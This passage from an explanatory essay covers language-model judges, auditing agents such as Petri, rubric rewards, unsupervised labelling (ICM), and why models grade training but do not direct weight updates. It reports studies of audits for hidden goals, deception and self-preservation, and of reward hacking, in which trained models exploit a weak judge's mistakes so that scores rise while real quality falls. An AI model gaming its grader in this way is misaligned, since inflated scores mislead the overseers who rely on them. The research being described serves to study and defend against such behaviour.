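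They also tested typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer without writing text. The table shows some of the results on ordinary user questions.

| Judge | Chose the preferred answer | Seconds per verdict | Cost per 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 65% | 2.3 | $7.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 76% | 3.3 | $2.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80% | 4.8 | $7.28 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80% | 3.0 | $1.48 |
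| Jev 1.13 (decision model) | 78% | 0.25 | $0.04 |

The true accuracy may be higher, because the preferences come from public training datasets in which some rejected answers are probably as good as the preferred ones.

Other biases remain. Adding padding, an emotional tone or an invented citation still turned many verdicts against the better answer. These tests probably overstate the bias somewhat, because distrusting an invented citation may be good judgement and the emotional rewrites may also have made answers less clear.

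High agreement with people can also be misleading, because two raters sometimes agree by luck. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, corrected for this in about 541,000 judgements by 21 models, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. On one popular benchmark, judges with 85% agreement had a kappa of only about 0.48. Luck doesn't seem to explain the whole drop. With two equally common verdicts, chance agreement is 50%, and 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. The rest probably comes from ties, which the 85% figure leaves out. On a benchmark with objectively correct answers, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.875.

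Judges also favour their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used criteria that a program could check, and found that a judge could be over 50% more likely to pass an answer that failed them if the judge had written it. Hiding the author's name barely helps, and in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, the bias was slightly smaller when judges knew who had written each answer.

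### Agents that audit models

A judge can only grade the behaviour it is shown, so some evaluations add an auditing agent that looks for bad behaviour. One example is Petri, the tool used to measure Claude Sonnet 5's attempts to improve Opus 4.8. A researcher describes a scenario in a few sentences. The agent then plays the user, invents documents and tools, and goes back to try another approach if the first fails. A judge scores each conversation on 36 dimensions, such as deception and self-preservation.

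Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports tests of 14 models on 111 scenarios for the first release. Five language models took turns as auditor and as judge, which produced 2,775 sets of scores for each model tested. According to Anthropic, Petri has been part of the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

In 2025, Anthropic tested three such agents on models with planted problems to find out how much the agents miss. The first found a hidden goal in 13% of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The second found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read through the conversations it flagged. The third wrote tests for a given behaviour, and 88% of the tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it.

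Audit results also depend on the setup. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave Petri's auditor extra material, such as a codebase or records of the model's past behaviour, and found no consistent effect across conditions.

### From a verdict to an update

A judge affects the weights only when someone uses its verdicts in training. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, describe how to do this with a rubric, a list of criteria written for one question. If $c_j$ is 1 when the judge finds criterion $j$ satisfied and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight, the reward is

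$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Suppose a user asks a chat model about a plan to buy umbrellas for $10 and sell them for $8. The rubric has three criteria: the answer points out that every sale loses money (weight 1.0), suggests a specific change (0.7), and is encouraging (0.3).

Answer A begins with "Unfortunately", explains the loss and suggests a higher price, so it scores $1.7/2.0 = 0.85$. Answer B begins with "Brilliant" and offers only praise, so it scores $0.3/2.0 = 0.15$. The average is 0.5, so every token in A gets an advantage of +0.35 and every token in B gets −0.35.

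If the model gave "Unfortunately" a probability of 20% as the first word and "Brilliant" 60%, the update pushes each word's score in the network's last layer by the correction from ordinary text prediction, multiplied by the advantage.

| First word | Push from answer A | Push from answer B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unfortunately" | +0.28 | +0.07 | +0.35 |
| "Brilliant" | −0.21 | −0.14 | −0.35 |

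If the scores moved by these amounts, the probability of "Unfortunately" would rise to 31% and "Brilliant" would fall to 47%. A real step is much smaller, but it makes similar corrections at every later word. Backpropagation then calculates what these corrections imply for each parameter. By contrast, the judge only had to decide whether each answer met three criteria.

Many versions of GRPO also divide the advantages by the standard deviation of the scores. With only two answers, the resulting advantages are always +1 and −1, even if the scores are 0.51 and 0.49. A tiny grading error could then reverse the update, which is one reason to compare more answers at a time.

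### Results with rubrics

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B using 16 answers per question, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. In one experiment, they trained on about 3,500 medical questions from HealthBench and tested on 1,000 others. The judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10 instead of using the weighted formula.

| What the judge had when rating answers | HealthBench score after training |
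|---|---|
| The question and the answer only | 23.9% |
| A reference answer as well | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a language model | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by a language model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

Rubrics written by a language model worked about as well as human ones when the model had a good answer to base them on. GPT-4o mini also graded the final test, so some of the improvement may come from learning what that model scores highly. But rubrics also helped on a set of multiple-choice science questions, with a relative improvement of up to 7% over plain ratings.

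### Training without human labels

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) removes human labels altogether. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), a pretrained model labels a set of claims as true or false, and an algorithm searches for labels that support one another. It tries to maximize

$$U = \alpha P - I.$$

$P$ measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, $I$ counts contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. For example, if "honesty is more harmless than lying" is labelled true, the model can more easily predict that "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" is also true. Counting contradictions stops the algorithm from giving every claim the same label.

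The search starts with a few random labels, typically eight, and adds or revises one at a time. It keeps changes that raise $U$ and, to avoid getting stuck, occasionally keeps one that lowers it. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

Models trained this way judged maths solutions correctly 77.0% of the time, compared with 78.1% for models trained on the correct labels. When choosing the more helpful and harmless of two answers, they scored 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for models trained on crowdworkers' labels.

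Wen and colleagues also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of answers, trained a reward model on them, and used that model to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. Another reward model graded both assistants, so the comparison doesn't show which one people would prefer.

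ICM can only bring out concepts the model has already learned. When the researchers defined good poems as those that mention the sun, ICM did no better than guessing. The model learned its concepts from text written by people, so *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) describes the whole process, including pretraining, as semi-supervised.

### Curation, evaluation and updating compared

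Language models have taken over much of data curation and evaluation, but hardly any of the updating. Six conditions help to explain the difference.

| Condition | Curation | Evaluation | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input is text a model can read | Yes | Yes | Mostly no |
| The output is small | Yes for grades, no for rewritten text | Yes | Only for compact changes |
| The work can run in parallel and off the critical path | Yes | In parallel, but training may have to wait for rewards | Mostly no |
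| Single errors average out | Random ones do | Random ones do | Not when edits are few and large |
| A person can check the verdict | Yes, but not its effect on training | Usually | Only by testing the network |
| A cheap incumbent already does the job | Only crude filters | Not for open-ended answers | Yes |

Language models used for evaluation read web pages, answers and conversations, the kind of material they learn from. A model directing updates would have to work with weights or gradients, or with summaries of them that may leave out important information.

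A preference between two answers takes only one bit of output, so the labels for ICM's 5,000 pairs totaled 5,000 bits. Rewriting web pages takes far more output, but language models write ordinary text well. A complete weight update is far too long for a language model to write, although a compact one is not.

Language models can grade many answers in parallel because one answer's grade doesn't depend on another's. A batch of 96 questions with 16 answers each needs 1,536 verdicts. GPT-6.1 Sol would take about 83 minutes to produce them one after another, but only a few seconds if enough copies worked at once, and they would cost about $4. Developers can finish curation before training starts and audit a saved checkpoint while training continues, but rewards have to arrive before the update that uses them. Decisions about updates are harder to make in parallel, because the best change at step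 1,001 depends on the weights that step 1,000 produced.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Over many answers, the noise pushes the weights in different directions and largely cancels out, while the bias keeps pushing them in the same direction.

Asking a judge again doesn't remove its bias. If the errors of $n$ votes have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, averaging the votes multiplies the variance of the error by

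$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}.$$

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated votes by Qwen3 judges. At a correlation of 0.95, using five votes instead of one reduces the variance by only 4%. Five votes raised the smallest judge's accuracy from 46.3% to 48.2%. Mixing judges from different companies may help, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites evidence that the errors of large models are highly correlated even across companies.

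If a language model updated weights through thousands of small changes, its random errors would average out there too, as noise in gradients does. But the weight edits so far have been few and often large, so a single mistake could do lasting damage. Gemini's edit to make a model add 7 left the model unable to predict ordinary text.

A person can check a language model's grade by reading the answer it graded, although some answers require an expert, and future ones may be beyond any expert. People can check a data filter's grades in the same way, but they can't tell by reading the pages it keeps what the network will learn from them, as the experiment with owls and number sequences showed. Even when a person can read an edit to the weights, finding its side effects takes testing.

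Zheng and colleagues called human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly". If a person took two minutes per verdict, the 1,536 verdicts for one training step would take 51 hours. For curation, the existing methods were hand-written rules and simple classifiers. Language models could be useful for both evaluation and curation once they were roughly as good as the existing methods and much cheaper or faster.

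An update director would have to replace backpropagation, which computes every entry of the gradient with about as much compute as two extra forward passes. It would use far more compute at first, so its updates would have to be much better to make it worth using. This is the biggest difference between the three jobs, and the one better language models are least likely to remove.

### Evaluation was not easy either

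Language-model judges are especially vulnerable in training, where the model being trained can learn to exploit their mistakes. So although language models took over evaluation despite serious weaknesses, similar weaknesses may still be a reason to keep them from directing updates.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge and had three stronger models check its verdicts. Every 25 steps, they looked at the criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied. The share of these that all three checkers rejected rose from 39% at first to 65% by the end. The judge often passed an answer that met only part of a criterion or was merely on the right topic.

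*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores from the judge used in training climbed to 72%, while scores from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% and then fell. The training judge's scores alone would not have revealed this decline. Labs often train with a weaker judge because stronger ones cost more, and in this case the stronger judge cost 20 times as much per token.

Better judges and changing rubrics reduce the problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues used the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%. Yang, Guo and colleagues ignored a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step so that no single trick would always raise the score. This increased the stronger judge's scores late in training by up to 7 points. But even a good judge is limited by its rubric. In one of Mahmoud and colleagues' comparisons, judges with the rubric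 preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and less concise.

A language model doesn't have to be reliable for developers to use it. Models used as judges have improved a great deal since 2023, and models may also become much better at reading and editing weights. But labs accepted flawed judges because the other ways of grading open-ended answers were so slow or crude, and they have no such reason to let a flawed model direct weight updates.

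Evaluation can test this explanation, because programs could already do some of its tasks reliably and with little compute. A program can compare a maths answer with the known solution, or run code against a set of tests. Labs still use these programs as rewards, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, finds that language-model judges complement them rather than merely replace them. One system it describes uses exact checks for problems with a definite answer and a judge for open-ended questions, and performs better than it does with either alone.
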